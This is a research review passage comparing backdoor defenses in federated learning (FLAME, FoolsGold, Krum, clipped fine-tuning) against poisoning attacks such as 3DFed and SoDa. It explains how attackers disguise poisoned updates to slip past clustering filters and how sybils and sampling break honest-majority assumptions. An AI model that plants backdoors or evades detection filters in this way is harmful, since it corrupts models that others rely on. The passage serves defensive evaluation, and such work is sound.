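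## The critics' case: outlier filters always leave room for a small deviation

Fenaux and colleagues argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that every filter needs a repair step like CLIP-Fed's. FLAME and DeepSight both rely on the adversary's dilemma, which Fenaux and colleagues believe leaves room for updates that are ordinary enough to pass the filter and still strong enough to plant the backdoor.

### Deviation and the two kinds of defense

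They describe an attack by its deviation δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one:

δ = ‖ū_malicious − ū_honest‖

If the honest updates average (1, 0) and the malicious ones average (1, 0.5), for example, δ is 0.5.

Fenaux and colleagues then sort defenses by the deviations they can stop. The "anvil" works against large deviations and consists of filters that reject outliers and averaging rules that limit the influence of extreme updates. The "hammer" is supposed to work against small deviations and consists of methods that remove a backdoor already in the model. One such method is fine-tuning, in which the server trains the model further on trusted, clean data.

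A filter or fine-tuning alone leaves a gap, and combining them closes it only if fine-tuning can remove every backdoor the filter lets through. Suppose the filter lets through attacks with δ up to 3, and fine-tuning can remove backdoors with δ up to 2. An attack with a δ of 2.5 survives both. Adding another filter helps only if it rejects everything above 2, and a filter that strict may also reject honest clients with unusual data.

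The critics are almost certainly right that a filter that accepts some variation among honest clients must also accept a small deviation by an attacker. A malicious client that knows an honest update can send a copy of it, which a filter that only compares updates cannot distinguish from the original, and can then move slightly away from that copy. But it doesn't follow that such a small deviation can carry a backdoor, or that fine-tuning would remove the backdoor if it did. The claim that a real filter and a real repair method can together stop backdoors at every size of deviation is a conjecture about how neural networks learn, supported by experiments.

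How dangerous an attack is also depends on the number of malicious clients, not just the deviation δ. If m of n clients are malicious, under plain averaging they move the global model by (m/n) · δ compared with the honest average. With 20 clients and a δ of 0.5, one attacker moves it by 0.025 and eight move it by 0.2.

### Does FLAME's noise close the gap?

Fenaux and colleagues class FLAME as a combination of defenses that still leaves room for a small deviation. Its filter acts on updates that stand out by angle and its clipping on those that stand out by length, and the server never retrains the model on clean data.

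Nguyen and colleagues disagree, because they added noise specifically to deal with poisoned models that resemble honest ones. The dispute is therefore about whether noise can replace a repair step.

The best evidence for FLAME on this point comes from a test in which its filter, on its own, missed every poisoned model. The test used device traffic and 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated poisoned models from honest ones. Only 33% of the models the filter admitted were honest, so it must have admitted about 40 honest models and rejected about 80. Clipping and noise still reduced backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0%. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by saying that poisoned models have less impact when they stay close to honest ones.

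This test confirms the critics' point about filters, since models that the filter could not distinguish from honest ones carried a fully working backdoor. It also shows that the rest of FLAME can stop the backdoors that the filter misses, at least on this dataset. But the attackers only varied how much of their data they poisoned, and did not adjust their updates to the filter's decisions in each round.

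### An attacker who sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues tested a much stronger attacker, who sees all the honest updates in a round and knows the server's algorithm and settings. This attacker can work out in advance how the server will treat any update. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to 8 of them malicious, and counted an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy exceeded 50%.

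| Defense | Backdoor accuracy, 2 malicious clients | Backdoor accuracy, 8 malicious clients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Fixed clipping bound | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 55.6% | 98.3% |

Small differences between rows mean little because the figures for FLAME come from the revised paper and the others from an earlier version. With two malicious clients, FLAME clearly weakened the attack but did not stop it, and with eight it made almost no difference. FLAME's majority cluster needs only 11 of 20 clients, so if all eight attackers get into a cluster of that size, only three of its members are honest.

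A single malicious client defeated Krum, reaching a backdoor accuracy of 96.9%. In one such run, the server picked the malicious update every time, and main-task accuracy was higher than with honest clients alone, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the attack. The revised paper also covers Multi-Metrics, a filter that combines several measures of distance. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that defenses without a well-matched repair step are easy to break, often with a single malicious client.

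A real attacker would have to intercept the honest updates or break into the server to see them. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense and fully controls the malicious clients, but they do not assume access to honest updates. FLAME's failure in these tests therefore doesn't prove that a realistic attacker would succeed. Seeing the honest updates probably helps an attacker more when clients' data differ. When all clients have similar data, it may help little, because the attacker can get a fair estimate of those updates by training honestly on the malicious clients' own data.

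### Filtering first, then fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues' own defense keeps the filter and adds fine-tuning after federated training ends. The server trains the finished model further on clean images it holds, raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step). Large steps help overwrite the backdoor, but on federated models they also destroyed accuracy on ordinary inputs, so Fenaux and colleagues clip the gradients to limit how much each step can change the model.

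FLAME followed by this clipped fine-tuning was not defeated in any setting tested, and neither were Krum and Multi-Metrics. The earlier version of the paper gives detailed results for several other combinations. The table shows the backdoor accuracy remaining after fine-tuning on 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data, when the trigger was a simple pattern in the image. Median of means, the third defense listed, averages the clients within random groups, then takes the median of the group averages for each weight.

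| Defense before fine-tuning | 1 malicious client | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.5% | 93.7% | 91.5% | 98.7% |
| Fixed clipping bound | 17.3% | 40.3% | 67.9% | 84.0% |
| Median of means | 4.8% | 84.7% | 96.7% | 90.8% |
| Krum | 11.7% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 36.3% |

Neither fine-tuning nor Krum stopped the attack alone, but together they kept backdoor accuracy below 50% throughout. This is good evidence that the two kinds of defense can complement each other. The result also held when Fenaux and colleagues divided the images unevenly among the clients. With Krum, backdoor accuracy reached at least 96.8% before fine-tuning and stayed below 50% afterward.

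But combining one defense of each kind does not guarantee protection. A fixed clipping bound followed by fine-tuning failed with four or more malicious clients, and median of means followed by fine-tuning failed with two. The theory allows for such failures because the ranges that two defenses cover may not overlap, but the server cannot use it to check for overlap in advance.

The 50% standard for calling a defense "undefeated" is also modest. Krum with fine-tuning met it against eight attackers, even though the protected model still gave the attacker's answer on 36.3% of trigger inputs. Nguyen and colleagues aimed for 0%. FLAME narrowly failed the 50% standard with two malicious clients.

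### Are small deviations easier to remove?

The theory predicts that fine-tuning removes backdoors with small deviations more easily than ones with large deviations. Some of Fenaux and colleagues' own results suggest the opposite. In the earlier version, they also tested existing attacks that do not adapt to the defense, including model replacement, which sends very long updates, and Neurotoxin, which sends short ones.

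| Attack | Backdoor accuracy with Krum, before fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy with fine-tuning only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model replacement (long updates) | 100.0% | 6.3% |
| Neurotoxin (short updates) | 4.2% | 99.0% |

Krum should have stopped the long updates and fine-tuning should have stopped the short ones, but the opposite happened. Krum and fine-tuning together still stopped both attacks, so the advice to use both still holds. The results cast some doubt on the theory but do not refute it, because an update's length is not the same as its deviation from honest updates. They suggest that something other than size determines whether fine-tuning works.

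Research on centrally trained models raises similar doubts. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 models by poisoning different shares of the training images. Ordinary fine-tuning worked well against most of the attacks when at least 10% of the images were poisoned, but when only 1% were, it left backdoor accuracy at 99.8% for a simple trigger. Min and colleagues found that with few poisoned images, the network represents trigger images much like ordinary images of the target class, which makes the two hard to separate. Resetting the output layer and retraining the rest of the network reduced backdoor accuracy to 3.2% but also lowered main-task accuracy by about three points.

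A low share of poisoned images does not necessarily mean a small deviation. Still, the study shows that a backdoor that takes less data to plant can be harder to remove, and that the fine-tuning method matters a lot. Like resetting the output layer, the large training steps that Fenaux and colleagues use may help by moving the model further from its backdoored state.

The shape of the trigger can matter too. Lian and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, a repair method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. When attackers split the trigger into pieces at the corners of the image, the backdoor kept 23 percentage points more accuracy after the repair than a backdoor with a complete trigger.

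This affects how much we can conclude from the undefeated record. Fenaux and colleagues assume that larger deviations are harder to remove, so their attacker makes the deviation as large as the filter allows. If size is not what matters most, a different attack might survive fine-tuning better. They tested one existing attack designed to survive fine-tuning, Forget-Me-Not, with eight malicious clients and no filter. Fine-tuning reduced its backdoor accuracy from 95.5% to 35.7%. An attack designed both to survive fine-tuning and to evade the filter would be a harder test.

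### The price of trusted data

FLAME needs no data on the server, whereas Fenaux and colleagues give the server clean, labeled images. Their comparison shows what a defender can do with this extra data, but it doesn't establish that a better filter could have achieved the same without it.

Fine-tuning uses few images, but the number matters. Krum with fine-tuning stopped every attack with either 500 or 2,000 images, but main-task accuracy fell by 10 to 18 percentage points with 500 and by at most about 4 with 2,000. More data did not always make the model safer. A fixed clipping bound with fine-tuning stopped six of eight attacks with 500 images and only four with 2,000. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a model trained on very few images overfits to them and forgets more of what it had learned, including the backdoor.

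If the server had enough clean data, it could train the whole model without the clients. Fenaux and colleagues acknowledge this, and their test on handwritten digits comes close to that point. A model trained only on the server's 2,400 digits was 94.7% accurate, while the federated models were at least 97.4% accurate after fine-tuning, so the clients' data added as little as 2.7 points.

The server's images in these experiments also came from the same dataset as the clients'. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) repaired backdoored image models with clean images from the original training set, and then with brighter, synthetic or outside images. Data that differed from the training set lowered main-task accuracy considerably, especially for methods based on fine-tuning. It sometimes made the backdoor easier to remove, probably because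 it pushed the model further from its original weights. A company might find suitable public photographs for an image classifier, but public text is a poor substitute for private messages.

The server also has to choose a limit for the gradients without being able to measure backdoor accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues set this limit by experiment, using different values for different defenses and amounts of data. The number of training passes is easier to choose because the server can measure accuracy on ordinary images, and in their tests of Krum, backdoor accuracy had settled by the time that accuracy did.

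Fine-tuning at the end also leaves anyone who uses the model during training vulnerable, since in most of these tests the backdoor worked almost perfectly before the repair. A keyboard model that trains continuously would need repeated repairs, but Fenaux and colleagues' main experiments test only one, after the last round.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, reject the assumption that a federated server has clean data and try to repair the model with information from the clients. Each client looks for suspicious examples in its own data and trains a small generator to imitate them. The server combines the generators, produces artificial examples and trains the model to give no clear answer on them. In tests with up to 40% malicious clients, this reduced backdoor accuracy to as little as 3.9%, with main-task accuracy above 91%. However, the method uses some clean reference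 examples to preserve ordinary accuracy, and it assumes that malicious clients train their generators honestly. It therefore removes the need for most of the trusted data but depends on the attackers' cooperation, which Fenaux and colleagues' attacker would have no reason to give.

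## Do honest clients form the largest dense cluster?

FLAME's filter keeps one dense group with more than half of the clients, so it works only if that group is honest. This requires an honest majority in the system, an honest majority in each round, and enough honest clients that send similar updates. Each condition can hold without the next, which is easy to overlook. Gai and colleagues, for example, assume that most clients are honest and infer that the majority cluster will contain mostly honest models.

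Counting alone supports this inference only when attackers are few. With 100 clients, the cluster has at least 51 members. If 20 clients are malicious, at least 31 of those members must be honest, whatever the updates look like. If 40 are malicious, only 11 members must be honest. An honest majority inside the cluster is certain only with 25 or fewer malicious clients. With more, it depends on which updates are similar to each other.

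### An honest majority in the system

Nguyen and colleagues assume that attackers control fewer than half of the clients, and they tested this limit by varying the malicious share from 25% to 60%. Below 50%, the filter admitted only honest models in the image, text and device traffic tests, and backdoor accuracy was 0%. Above 50%, the defense failed because the poisoned models were the majority. In the image test, the filter still rejected some poisoned models that were unlike the rest, but most got through.

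In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh consider such assumptions unrealistic because one attacker can join under many false identities, known as sybils. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each of which held images of a single digit. Adding one malicious client with 1s labeled as 7s caused the model to classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and adding two raised this to 96.2%. The objection is stronger for a phone app that anyone can install than for a group of hospitals that know each other.

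### An honest majority in every round

The server usually trains with a small random sample of clients, which can contain a malicious majority even if the population does not. Suppose 30% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 10 clients per round. The chance that 6 or more of them are malicious is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 10, or about 4.7%

Over 100 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. In another 10% of rounds, exactly five clients are malicious, so the five honest clients are one short of the six needed to form a cluster.

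Larger samples reduce the risk quickly:

| Clients per round | Malicious majority in a given round | In at least one of 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.7% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.6% | 47% |
| 50 | 0.09% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Even one round with a malicious majority can matter, since a single malicious client in one round was enough to plant a backdoor in an undefended model. FLAME's clipping offers little protection in such a round, because the majority also controls the median update length, which FLAME uses as the clipping bound.

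Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sample size that is large enough to avoid the problem. If a share β of the population is malicious, the server keeps an honest majority in all T rounds with probability at least p if it samples at least

n = ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D + 2, where D = ½ ln(1 / (4β(1 − β)))

clients per round, with the fraction rounded up. For 100 rounds and p = 99%, this gives 23 clients when 10% of the population is malicious and 124 when 30% is. The rule is cautious, since the table shows that 100 clients would already do in the second case.

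Allouah and colleagues also trained a handwriting classifier for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Their defense was different from FLAME, and their attacks ruined the model instead of planting a backdoor, so this threshold may not apply to FLAME. The sampling problem still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the malicious clients send.

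Nguyen and colleagues' test with a varying number of clients does not address this problem, because no round could have had a malicious majority.

### A majority without a cluster

Honest clients can be a majority in the round and still not form the largest dense cluster. Suppose nine clients send updates that lie in one plane. Five clients are honest, and their updates point at 0, 3, 7, 12 and 50 degrees. The other four send poisoned updates that point at 70, 71, 72.5 and 74.5 degrees. The minimum cluster size is 5.

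| Cosine distance reached | Groups |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0006 | the four poisoned clients |
| 0.0038 | the four poisoned clients; the honest clients at 0, 3, 7 and 12 degrees |
| 0.0603 | the four poisoned clients and the honest one at 50 degrees; the other four honest clients |
| 0.2120 | everyone |

The honest client at 50 degrees is 38 degrees from its nearest honest neighbor but only 20 from the nearest attacker, so it is clustered with the attackers. Their group is the first to reach five members. By the simple stability score used earlier, this group scores 59 and the group of all nine scores 42, so the filter admits four poisoned models and one honest model. The malicious share rises from 44% before filtering to 80% after. In the earlier seven-client example, the filter only rejected the unusual honest client, but here that client gives the attackers' group a majority of the nine clients.

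The example works because only five of the nine clients are honest, and they need all five to form a cluster. With 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, the 60 honest clients can still form a cluster if unusual data separates up to 9 of them from the rest. With 20 malicious clients, the 80 honest ones can still form a cluster if it separates up to 29.

A smaller group of attackers would need to have more honest clients in its cluster, which is possible when honest data are varied. Suppose every honest update is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a personal part of length 2, with each personal part at right angles to the shared part and to all the other personal parts. The cosine distance between any two honest updates is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The attackers all send the shared part plus the same backdoor part, which has length 1 and is at right angles to everything else. Their distance from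 each honest update is 1 − 1/√10, or about 0.68.

So every honest client is closer to the attackers than to any other honest client, even though the backdoor accounts for half of each poisoned update's squared length. Real distances would vary, and honest clients would join the attackers' cluster one at a time. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the filter stops adding clients at a bare majority of 51, it keeps all 20 attackers and 31 honest clients, which raises the malicious share from 20% to 39%.

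This attack requires an estimate of the shared part. Fung and colleagues point out that anyone who receives the global model can work out the average update by comparing the model with the previous round's. FLAME's noise would blur that estimate, but attackers can also make their own by training honestly on clean data. How well the attack works depends on how much real updates have in common, which has to be measured.

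### How uneven data affect the filter

Nguyen and colleagues varied how non-IID the client data were on CIFAR-10. They assigned each client to one of the ten image classes, drew a fixed fraction of its images from that class, and drew the rest at random. At 0%, clients have similar data, and at 100%, each has only one class. Against the constrain-and-scale attack, the filter admitted only honest models when this fraction was low but failed to detect the poisoned ones when it was very high.

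Backdoor accuracy was still 0% at every setting, so clipping and noise must have stopped the attack where the filter failed. Main-task accuracy was 91.9% when the fraction was 60% and 91.0% when it was 100%. FLAME also stopped an edge-case attack that used projected gradient descent, at every degree of unevenness tested. However, these results come from a round near the end of training, when discarding honest updates does little harm, so they do not show what would happen if the filter made the same mistakes from the start.

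The filter fails at 100% because the honest clients are split into small groups. If 80 honest clients are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has eight. Twenty attackers who send similar updates then form a larger group than any single class, and the honest clients would have to combine seven classes to reach 51.

An honest client with uneven data can also look like an attacker. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studies decentralized learning, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbors instead of through a server. A participant whose data are mostly of one class pushes the model toward that class, and its neighbors can mistake this for a backdoor. To tell the two apart, each neighbor tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model it received. The reconstructions tend to resemble each other if the backdoor is real, and look like unrelated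 random patterns if it is a false alarm. This check uses the neighbors' own clean data, which FLAME's server does not have.

### How many honest clients the filter drops

Nguyen and colleagues give percentages for the filter but not the number of clients it removed. On Reddit and device traffic, where the filter removed every poisoned model, its removal precision of 22.2% and 59.5% fits the following counts, which are close to those in the DeepSight comparison:

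| Dataset | Clients removed | Poisoned clients removed | Honest clients removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | 45 of 100 | 10 of 10 | 35 of 90 (39%) |
| Device traffic | 42 of 100 | 25 of 25 | 17 of 75 (23%) |

The figures for Krum support these counts. Krum keeps one model and removes the other 99. In both tests it kept a poisoned model, so it removed 9 poisoned models on Reddit and 24 on device traffic. These are 9.1% and 24.2% of the 99 removed models, which match the percentages in the paper.

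The same method does not work for CIFAR-10. Krum's figure is 8.2%, or 4 of 49, which fits 50 clients with 5 poisoned. That would explain why 90% of the models that Auror admitted were honest, but it conflicts with the 100 clients and 20% malicious share that Nguyen and colleagues describe. FLAME's figures fit neither setup. With 5 poisoned clients, its removal precision of 23.8% would mean 5 of 21, so the filter would have removed every poisoned model and admitted only honest ones, yet only 86.2% of the models it admitted were honest. The percentages may be averages over rounds with different numbers of clients.

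Nguyen and colleagues define the true negative rate (TNR) inconsistently. They describe it in words as the share of honest models that the filter admits, which is the usual meaning, but their formula divides by the number of admitted models. They report a TNR of 100% for a test in which half of the clients were malicious and the filter admitted everyone. That is correct under the usual meaning, but their formula gives 50%. They also call the CIFAR-10 data highly IID in one place and non-IID in another, so it is unclear how varied the honest clients were in their main image tests.

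On Reddit and device traffic, the majority cluster was entirely honest but left out a substantial minority of honest clients. The percentages don't show whether the filter drops the same clients in every round. If it does, those clients suffer the harm that concerns DeepSight's designers, but if the dropped clients change from round to round, the model still learns from everyone eventually.

### The opposite assumption: attackers are the similar ones

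Fung and colleagues built their defense, FoolsGold, on the idea that sybils resemble each other more than honest clients do, because sybils share a goal while honest clients each have their own data. FoolsGold's server therefore treats close similarity as a sign of an attack, whereas FLAME's server treats it as a sign of honesty.

For each client, the server adds up all the updates it has sent so far, because individual updates vary a lot by chance. It then finds the highest cosine similarity between that sum, Hᵢ, and any other client's:

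cᵢ = max over j of cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)

The client's initial weight in the average is 1 − cᵢ. If two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 and the most similar pair of honest clients has a similarity of 0.2, each sybil gets a weight of 0.05 and each client in the honest pair gets 0.8. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes them toward 0 or 1. In this example, that leaves the sybils with no influence. A further correction reduces the penalty for honest clients that resemble a sybil.

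FoolsGold does not require an honest majority. In the first version of their paper, Fung and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with 10 honest clients and 990 sybils that all labeled 1s as 7s, and it stopped the attack. FLAME's filter would presumably have selected the sybils as its majority cluster.

FoolsGold has the opposite weakness. It did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. On network intrusion data, it also penalized an honest client for resembling that attacker. When Fung and colleagues gave honest clients increasingly similar data, FoolsGold still stopped the attack in almost every case, but main-task accuracy fell because honest clients began to look like sybils. The drop was severe on the intrusion data, which have only 41 features. On digits and product reviews, accuracy was still good when all clients had the same classes, so FoolsGold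 tolerates more overlap in honest clients' data than its premise suggests.

In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, FoolsGold did better than FLAME's filter on Reddit, removing all the poisoned models and no honest ones. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold removed no poisoned models.

Attackers can also avoid resembling each other. Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client a different dataset, which they argue makes poisoned updates point in different directions. In their CIFAR-10 test with a fixed trigger pattern, backdoor accuracy was 86.5% with FoolsGold and 58.2% with plain averaging. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, FoolsGold reduced main-task accuracy from 74.8% to 10.2% without any attack. Its premise is therefore unreliable even on data that are naturally divided by person.

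FLAME's filter works better than FoolsGold when honest clients have similar data and attackers are a minority, but FoolsGold works better when honest clients' data vary widely and several attackers share a goal. If both honest and poisoned updates vary widely, neither method has a clear pattern to rely on.

### Recent work relies on both assumptions

Researchers still disagree about whether honest or malicious updates are more similar to each other. *GShield* (2025) assumes that the largest, densest cluster comes mostly from honest clients and uses it in early rounds to learn what normal updates look like. If that cluster were poisoned, it would distort all later checks.

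Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, assume instead that malicious updates are more alike than honest ones. They saw this pattern in a two-dimensional plot of updates to the model's last layer, from a test with 10% malicious clients. Their defense therefore splits clients into two groups and treats the one with more similar members as suspect. It also compares each client's update with that client's past behavior, but in this step it treats the smaller group as suspect, which relies on attackers being a minority.

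*EnCAgg* (2026) describes most honest updates as tightly clustered, with malicious ones further away, but also predicts that honest updates will be more dispersed than those of coordinated attackers. Both can be true in different rounds, but a server without access to the data can't determine which applies in a given round.

*FedGraph* (2026) provides indirect evidence from fine-tuning language models, where honest updates vary widely. Like FLAME, it requires a majority cluster and sets min_samples to 1, the loosest density requirement. Raising min_samples made the defense miss more poisoned updates and flag more honest ones. This suggests that the honest clients did not form a compact group, since a stricter density requirement should have done such a group little harm.

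### Poisoned updates in the middle of the crowd

FLAME's filter did worse in direct measurements than in the original tests. Dao and colleagues measured the share of poisoned models the filter removed in rounds with at least one attacker. IBA, in the last row, trains a separate model to generate triggers that suit the current global model.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed pattern | 11.5% | 69.4% |
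| Split trigger | 35.6% | 79.4% |
| Edge-case | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| IBA | 11.1% | 1.3% |

In rounds with no attacker, the filter wrongly removed 39.3% of honest models on FEMNIST. It removed poisoned models more often than that under the first two attacks, but much less often under the edge-case attack and IBA.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME did worse than chance against all four. In rounds with any attackers, about 15% of clients are malicious on average, so removing clients at random would give a removal precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was 4.1% for the fixed pattern. This is consistent with FLAME removing four of the ten clients in every round, the most its majority rule allows. If it did, it removed about 45% of the honest models but only 11.5% of the poisoned ones.

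The honest clients were in the majority, but their updates were too spread out, and the poisoned updates were closer to the middle. Bad luck in sampling cannot explain this result, because with 10 malicious clients in a population of 100, a sample of 10 has a malicious majority in only about one round in 30,000.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, deliberately produced a similar result. Their attack, SoDa, trains an image classifier to give the attacker's label to pictures unrelated to the classifier's task, such as handwritten digits. Each malicious client trains an honest model on its own clean data, then trains the poisoned model with a penalty for moving away from the honest one in distance or direction. The client therefore doesn't need to see anyone else's update.

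In a test with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, FLAME's filter admitted only 4.5% of the poisoned models without this disguise. With it, the filter admitted 63.3% of the poisoned models and 60.7% of the honest ones. When the penalty covered only direction, the filter admitted 71.8% of the poisoned models and 56.3% of the honest ones, so it was more likely to admit an attacker who copied the direction of an honest model than an honest client.

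Xu and colleagues also found that the filter admits far more poisoned models when the honest clients' data are non-IID. In a system with 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each round, it admitted 1.2% of poisoned models with IID data and 64.8% with non-IID data. Backdoor accuracy after all of FLAME's steps was 10.3% with IID data and almost 100% with non-IID data. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to greater divergence among honest models when the data are non-IID.

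### Which measurement would settle it

The most useful figure would be the malicious share before and after filtering. The filter helps if this share falls but concentrates the attackers if it rises. The papers do not report it directly, but it can be estimated from their percentages. The first three rows below use results from Nguyen and colleagues, the fourth from Dao and colleagues, and the last two from Xu and colleagues.

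| Test of FLAME's filter | Malicious share before | Malicious share after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, constrain-and-scale | 10% | 0% |
| Device traffic, constrain-and-scale | 25% | 0% |
| Device traffic, 5–20% of attackers' data poisoned | 40% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed pattern | 15% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated pictures, no disguise | 20% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated pictures, with disguise | 20% | 21% |

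The filter removes attackers whose updates stand out, but it did not help against the others and sometimes made matters worse. It is therefore unsafe to assume that honest clients form the largest dense cluster, since that depends on the attacker as well as the honest data.

A decisive experiment would record this share in every round of a full training run, on data naturally divided by person. It would vary the number of clients per round and include attackers who imitate honest updates. It would also record whether each honest client's nearest neighbor is honest or malicious, since a single client on the wrong side can decide the outcome, as in the nine-client example. The server would cluster the same clients twice, once by their updates and once by their full models, because a client's nearest neighbor can differ between the two.

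## Do clipping and noise remove what the filter lets through?

When FLAME's filter admits poisoned models, only clipping and noise can still stop the backdoor. The noise theorem gives no useful limit on how much of the backdoor can survive, so only experiments can settle the question, and their results conflict. Backdoor accuracy ends at or near 0% in most of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but ranges from less than 1% to 100% in other teams' tests of FLAME.

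### A filter that kept the attackers

The device-traffic test in which 80 of 200 clients lightly poisoned their data, to blend in with honest ones, isolates the question better than any other in the FLAME paper. Nguyen and colleagues ran it once with only the filter and once with all three steps:

| Measure | Filter only | All three steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Main-task accuracy | 92.0% | 100% |
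| Removal precision | 0% | 5.68% |
| Admitted honest share | 33.04% | 33.33% |

The percentages nearly determine how many clients the filter removed. A removal precision of 0% means that the filter admitted all 80 poisoned models. If exactly a third of the admitted models were honest, it admitted 120 models and removed 80, all of them honest. The figure of 5.68% fits 5 poisoned models among 88 removed, which leaves 37 honest models among 112 admitted, or 33.04%. The paper therefore seems to have swapped the honest shares of admitted models for the two cases, but the shares are so close that this hardly matters.

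| Run | Honest removed | Poisoned removed | Honest admitted | Poisoned admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter only | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| All three steps | 83 | 5 | 37 | 75 |

The filter caught no attackers in one run and five in the other, and it dropped about two thirds of the honest clients both times. Removing 80 clients at random would have caught about 32 attackers. After filtering, two thirds of the models being averaged were poisoned, compared with 40% without the filter. Clipping and noise still reduced backdoor accuracy to 0%.

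Nguyen and colleagues' test has no run with the filter and clipping alone, so it can't separate the effect of noise from that of clipping. They credit the noise with removing the backdoor, but there are signs that clipping had the larger effect. Main-task accuracy rose from 92% to 100% when the server added clipping and noise. Random noise rarely makes a model more accurate, so clipping probably explains this gain and may explain the loss of the backdoor too. DeepSight, which clips to the same median but adds no noise, also kept backdoor accuracy at 0% on device traffic when its filter missed all 25 poisoned models, each trained on 5% poisoned data.

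The amount of noise supports the same conclusion. If the 80 poisoned updates that passed the filter all had the length of the clipping bound S and the same direction, they would move the average of 120 models by 0.67S. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01S. It could not have canceled a shift 67 times its standard deviation, though it could have disturbed the weights that the backdoor relies on.

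In another test on device traffic, malicious clients added random noise to their own models to confuse the filter. With all three steps in place, backdoor accuracy was again 0%, and main-task accuracy was 100%.

### The same question on images

FLAME adds a tenth as much noise to image models as to traffic models, relative to the length of a typical update, so success on traffic models doesn't guarantee success on image models.

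Nguyen and colleagues' test with very uneven CIFAR-10 data is more informative. The filter missed the poisoned models, but backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%, so clipping and noise can be enough on images too, at least against the constrain-and-scale attack and near the end of training.

However, the paper's explanation does not match the algorithm. Nguyen and colleagues write that the server sets a higher noise level in this case because the filter has missed some poisoned models. In FLAME's algorithm, the noise level is λ times the median length of all updates, including those the filter rejects, so it does not depend on how many attackers the filter finds. Uneven data may make updates longer, which would increase the noise, but the server cannot detect missed attackers.

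### The dispute over 3DFed

The best-known claim to have beaten FLAME comes from Li, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *3DFed*. Their attack disguises poisoned models in several ways at once and adjusts the disguise each round using feedback from the global model. It is designed for attackers who do not know which defense the server uses, and they reported that it evaded every defense they tried, including FLAME and DeepSight. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *3DFed* reports backdoor accuracy under FLAME of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on both MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet.

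Nguyen and colleagues answered in an extended version of the FLAME paper. They ran the attack's published code at least 50 times per setting, with different random seeds, and varied how long the global model had trained before the attack began. They say the original experiment used the shortest of these training times for each dataset.

| Dataset | Epochs before the attack | Main-task accuracy | Average backdoor accuracy |
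| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 80.8% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 400, 600 or 800 | about 87% | 9.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.9% | 19.1% |
| MNIST | 20 | 99.1% | 20.4% |
| MNIST | 30 | 99.1% | 24.0% |
| MNIST | 50 | 99.1% | 29.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 to 40 | 61.1–66.8% | about 0.6% |

They conclude that FLAME stops 3DFed on all three datasets, and that backdoor accuracy falls to that of random guessing as the model converges. Random guessing would give the attacker's chosen label 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which have ten classes, and 0.5% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. The results for Tiny-ImageNet and the better-trained CIFAR-10 models support this conclusion.

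The other results do not. In the original CIFAR-10 setting, average backdoor accuracy was more than five times the chance level. That average covers 50 runs and could hide large differences between them, since it would be about the same if the attack succeeded completely in about half of the runs and failed in the rest. On MNIST, backdoor accuracy was two to three times the chance level and rose with longer training, the opposite of the trend Nguyen and colleagues describe. The MNIST model was about 99% accurate in every setting, so immaturity can't explain its backdoor either.

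Nguyen and colleagues also argue that 3DFed should not be expected to work because it addresses only clipping, not clustering or noise, and cannot keep its updates below a clipping bound that changes every round. This argument is weaker evidence than the reruns. The server shortens an update that exceeds the bound but still includes it in the average. The objection also applies mainly to an attack with a fixed setting, while Li and colleagues describe one that readjusts itself every round. And an attack can survive noise even if it wasn't designed to.

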